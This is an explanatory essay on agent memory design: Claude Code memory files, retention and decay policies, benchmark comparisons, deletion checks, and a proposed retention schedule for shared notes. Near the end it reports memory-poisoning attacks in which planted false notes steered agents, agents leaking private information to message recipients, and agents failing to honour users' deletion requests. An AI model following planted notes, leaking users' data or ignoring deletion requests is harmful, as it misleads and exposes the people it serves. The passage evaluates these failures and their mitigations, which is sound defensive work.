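Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the official guide to memory in Claude Code, recommends fewer than 200 lines per CLAUDE.md file. It suggests adding a line when Claude repeats a mistake, when a code review reveals something Claude should have known, or when a user retypes a correction from the previous session. It also suggests adding facts that a new teammate would need. The first three criteria rely on evidence that somebody has already needed the information, much like Eastwood's proposal to judge value by past use.

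Anthropic advises moving long procedures and rules for one part of a project into files that load only when relevant. It also tells teams to check periodically for outdated and conflicting instructions, because Claude may choose arbitrarily between contradictory rules. Claude Code removes hidden comments from the instruction file before passing it to the model, so a team could use them to record each rule's owner and review date without using any tokens.

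Claude Code also keeps its own notes by default. Claude records build commands, debugging insights, users' preferences and similar details if it predicts they will be useful in a future conversation. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of these notes at the start of each session. At about four characters per token, a full 25 KB is roughly 6,000 tokens, twice the size of the context file in the example.

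According to *Claude Code Memory*, a page on a personal website, the part of Claude's memory that loads is an index to longer notes, which Claude opens when it needs them. The notes stay on one computer, so a colleague's agent can't use them. Anything the whole team needs has to go into a shared file or knowledge base.

### How a memory system works

Suppose an agent that answers customers' emails learns that refunds over $200 need the manager's approval. A memory system can store the manager's message word for word or extract a short fact from it. The short version takes less space but may lose a detail, such as an exception for damaged goods.

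If the system already has a similar note, it can drop the repeat, mark the older note as replaced, or rewrite both as a summary. Some systems do this on a schedule. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a feature called dreaming, which reviews past sessions and stored memories, looks for patterns and reorganizes the notes. Anthropic says this can reveal recurring mistakes and shared preferences that a single agent would not notice (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026).

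Most systems retrieve notes by converting each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts with similar meanings. When a customer asks for a $250 refund, the system converts the request in the same way and gives the agent the few notes with the closest embeddings.

Expiry removes notes that seem to have lost their value. Kerestecioglu, Robsky and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents*, reduce a note's importance with age:

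importance after t hours = initial importance × e^(−0.001 × t)

A note's importance halves every 693 hours, or about 29 days, and falls to 12% of its starting value after 90 days. A refund rule may be just as valid on day 90 as on day 1, so age alone is a poor reason to discard it. The design also uses other signals, and it shortens a note in stages as its importance falls before removing it. The last stage leaves a "tombstone", which records only that the note existed.

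Deletion, unlike expiry, targets a particular note, usually at someone's request. The system has to find every copy of the information, including any summary that repeats it.

### Judging a retention policy without the future question

A memory system searches its notes after a question arrives, but it has to decide what to discard before then. A fair test of its retention policy must therefore withhold the question until those decisions are made. Otherwise, the test measures how well the system searches rather than how well it chooses what to keep.

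Chen and Cheng (2026), in *Learning What to Remember*, measured how much this matters using LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories in which the messages containing the evidence are marked. For each of 479 questions, a policy could keep 30% of roughly 500 messages. The table shows how much of the evidence remained.

| How the policy chose messages | Question visible | Question hidden |
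|---|---|---|
| Learned mix of four signals | 99.3% | 77.0% |
| Equal mix of the same signals | 93.9% | 65.7% |
| Similarity to what the user usually discusses | 51.8% | 51.8% |
| Reliability of the source | 49.7% | 49.7% |
| Most recent | – | 36.8% |
| Similarity to the question, or to the session's topic if hidden | 97.9% | 28.6% |

Selecting by similarity looks almost perfect when the policy has the question. Without the question, it does slightly worse than random selection, which would keep 30%. Hans Booms made a related objection to appraising records for future research.

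The best policy gives each message a value by adding up weighted signals:

value = 0.64 × reliability + 0.55 × emotional intensity + 0.23 × relevance to the user

Chen and Cheng found these weights by trying many combinations on half of the questions and testing the result on the rest. The fourth signal, similarity to the session's topic, got a weight of zero. Suppose a user's remark about a peanut allergy has invented scores of 1, 0.4 and 0.7 on the other three signals. Its weighted total is 0.64 + 0.22 + 0.16 = 1.02. A bland reply from the assistant, with invented scores of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5, totals 0.49 and would be dropped first.

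These weights suit personal conversations but might fail on a software project, where emotional intensity is probably a poor measure of a note's value. The experiment measured only whether evidence survived, not whether a model then answered correctly. Even the best policy lost 23% of the evidence, while keeping every message would have lost none.

### When discarding notes helps

Selection has a clearer advantage when much of the memory is junk. In *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Reddy (2026) tested a method called TraceRetain on an agent that did household tasks in a text simulation and stored a record of each attempt. TraceRetain scores the records on features such as success, age, frequency of use and duplication, and keeps the best 50.

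Reddy then made the memory noisy by adding three failed attempts at the same task after each real record, so that 75% of the entries were junk. A retrieved record counts as relevant if it describes a successful attempt at a similar task. The table shows one of the two versions of TraceRetain.

| Memory | Solved, ordinary | Solved, noisy | Relevant records retrieved, ordinary | Relevant records retrieved, noisy |
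|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 88% | – | – |
| Everything | 97.5% | 95% | 20.2% | 12.4% |
| Newest 50 | 96% | 94% | 15.8% | 3.8% |
| TraceRetain, best 50 | 96% | 97% | 16.9% | 16.6% |

On ordinary data, keeping everything worked as well as selecting what to keep. In the noisy test, the failed attempts described the same task as the query, so similarity search kept returning them. TraceRetain avoided most of this by giving failed attempts low scores.

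The differences in solved tasks between the three kinds of memory are too small to be meaningful, and the noisy test ran only once. Reddy also acknowledges that the noise targets exactly the features TraceRetain scores, which favors the method. In practice, a simple rule for discarding records is advisable unless the memory is demonstrably noisy.

Kerestecioglu and colleagues tested selection on highly repetitive real data, 120,000 events from 13,127 reports of bugs and other issues in Microsoft's code editor, VS Code. The system read the events in chronological order, so it could not use later events to decide what to keep. Of the events it kept, 97.2% proved relevant to later activity, compared with 75.4% when it kept everything. The store was also 58% smaller, mainly because the system removed exact and near duplicates.

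Precision does not measure how many useful events the system lost. If a full store has 1,000 events and 754 of them matter later, a store that is 58% smaller has 420, of which about 408 matter, so about 346 useful events are gone. Losing them would be harmless if they duplicated events that stayed, but precision alone can't show whether they did.

### The case for keeping everything

If storage is cheap and search works well, a team could keep every note and let agents find what they need. Kerestecioglu and colleagues' own results on LongMemEval support this. With 50 chat sessions per question, keeping and searching everything gave 78.4% accuracy. Removing duplicates first gave 76.8%, a difference within the margin of error. Merging similar messages into summaries reduced accuracy to 48.4%, because the summaries lost details needed to answer the questions.

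With 475 sessions, searching everything scored 71.2%. A selective store of 200,000 tokens scored nearly as well, at 70.1%, but one of 25,000 tokens scored only 38.8%. The VS Code events were full of repetition, but Kerestecioglu and colleagues point out that these conversations contain little, so anything the system removes is likely to be real information.

A broader comparison supports the same conclusion. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, November 2026), a set of benchmarks, tested several memory systems with the same model. LongMemEval and BEAM contain questions about long conversations, and STALE tests whether the agent notices that a stored fact is no longer true.

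| System | What it stores | LongMemEval | BEAM (1 million tokens) | STALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MilaMem | Original text, with outdated entries marked | 73.2% | 57.3% | 56.2% |
| HippoRAG 2 | Original passages, linked by the facts in them | 71.2% | 59.7% | 56.5% |
| Mem0 | Short extracted facts | 71.0% | 44.9% | 48.3% |
| Letta | Notes that an agent edits, plus an archive | 54.6% | 45.9% | 36.4% |
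| Simple baseline | Original text, giving the model the most recent part | 51.0% | 29.9% | 69.8% |

The two systems that keep and search the original text did best on the longest conversations. Each system ran only once, in one configuration, so small gaps between scores mean little. The simple baseline did best on STALE, probably because the model saw the history in order and could tell which statement came last. A search that returns an old fact without its replacement can mislead an agent, so a store that keeps everything should at least mark which facts have been replaced.

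Keeping everything searchable also takes time. HippoRAG 2 took about 1,533 seconds per LongMemEval question, mostly to process and store the history, compared with 3 seconds for the baseline. But it gave the model about 6,500 tokens per question, down from about 127,000 with the baseline.

A large memory can also expose more private information. When agents with HippoRAG 2 wrote messages on a user's behalf, 72% of the messages revealed something inappropriate for the recipient. With MilaMem, the figure was 58%, and it fell to 32% when a second model checked each retrieved note. Attackers can plant false notes too. MilaMem answered according to such notes in 60% of attacks, or 11% when a model checked notes both before storage and after retrieval.

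For a shared project, these results favor keeping original notes that are correct and not duplicated, letting agents search them, and loading very few automatically. Duplicates, failed attempts, replaced facts, and information that someone wants removed need separate treatment.

### Why deletion needs checking

A user who asks an agent to forget something can't assume that it will. Goel, Lavoie and colleagues had users ask agents to delete facts, and asked the same question before and after each request. MilaMem carried out 47% of the deletion requests, Letta 19%, and the other systems none. Requests to change a fact succeeded less than 4% of the time in every system.

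Some of these failures come from how the team connected the systems to the test. Mem0, for example, can delete a record by its number, but the test did not give the agent that function. Even a successful request to delete a note may leave a copy. MilaMem hides the note from searches but keeps it in a log of everything it has received.

A system can also avoid storing unwanted information. In another test, users told the system not to keep certain information, such as facts about their health. Without a filter, MilaMem could later return up to 100% of the forbidden facts. A filter reduced this to at most 16%, but also blocked about 16% of the facts the system was allowed to keep.

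### A retention schedule for a shared knowledge base

A team could use a retention schedule, as archivists do, to manage the notes that its people and agents share. The schedule here is an untested proposal based on archival practice and the memory experiments. Its intervals are starting points for a team to adjust.

| Type of note | Owner | Source of truth | Review | What ends it | Then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
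| Project rule, such as which tests to run | Lead developer | Project settings and code | Every 3 months | A tool enforces it, or the practice changes | Archive |
| Decision and its reason | Person who made it | Original message or minutes | Every 12 months | A later decision replaces it | Archive, with a link to the new one |
| Procedure, such as publishing a release | Person who runs it | Release script | Every 6 months and after a failed use | The team stops using it | Archive |
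| Lesson from a fault | Developer responsible for that part | Incident log or test | After 90 days | A fix or test makes it unnecessary | Delete |
| User's preference | The user | The user's own words | Every 6 months | The user changes or withdraws it | Delete |
| Plan, progress note or work summary | Person who assigned the task | Task tracker and change history | After 14 days | The task closes | Delete |
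| Log needed for audit or law | Compliance officer | The log itself | When legal requirements change | The required period ends | Officer decides |

If a note disagrees with its source of truth, people and agents should rely on the source. The refund rule is a decision, so the manager owns it and the manager's message is its source. If the manager raises the limit to $300, the old note moves to an archive outside the agents' normal searches, with a link to the new one. An agent answering a customer then sees only the current limit, but someone investigating last year's refunds can still find the old one.

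A note's owner should be a person, because an agent's involvement may end with the session. But a team that reviews each of its 500 notes four times a year, at two minutes per review, would need about 67 hours a year. To reduce that time, an agent could first compare each note with its source and ask the owner only about differences. If a review is overdue, the system should mark the note as unconfirmed and not delete it automatically.

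A change in a note's source can trigger a review before its scheduled date. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a knowledge map that stores a hash of its source, a short code that changes whenever the source does. If the release script changes, the system can immediately flag the procedure that depends on it.

The schedule should also let an agent remove exact copies on its own, but require it to keep the originals whenever it combines different notes into a summary, because merging messages into summaries sharply reduced accuracy in Kerestecioglu and colleagues' tests.

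Before relying on the schedule, a team could test it on past work. It would apply the rules to a copy of the knowledge base from three months ago, without looking at what happened next. Agents would then repeat the tasks of those three months, once with the reduced set of notes and once with the full set. The team would compare success, cost and how often the agents followed outdated notes.

### Safeguards against losing or trusting the wrong note

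Each note should record who or what wrote it, when, from which session or source, and whether a person has confirmed it. This lets an agent give a manager's instruction more weight than another agent's guess. Chen and Cheng gave reliability the largest weight in their policy and scored it higher for users' statements than for the model's. If somebody discovers a planted note, the team can also use this record to find others from the same source.

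Deleted notes should first be kept for a recovery period, perhaps 30 days, where agents do not search. The owner can restore a note during that time. After that, the system permanently removes the note and leaves a tombstone recording the type of note, the date and the rule that applied, but none of the content.

The law may not allow a 30-day wait when someone asks to have personal information erased. The system should remove that information from summaries, search indexes and backups as well, by the legal deadline. To check that the information is gone, the team can ask the agent the same question before and after the deletion, as Goel, Lavoie and colleagues did.

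Logs needed for audits or legal duties should not expire automatically, and they belong in separate storage where agents can't edit or delete them. If a dispute or investigation begins, the compliance officer should be able to suspend the schedule for any related notes, including those already in the recovery period. The officer would also decide what to do when a user asks the team to erase something the law requires it to keep.
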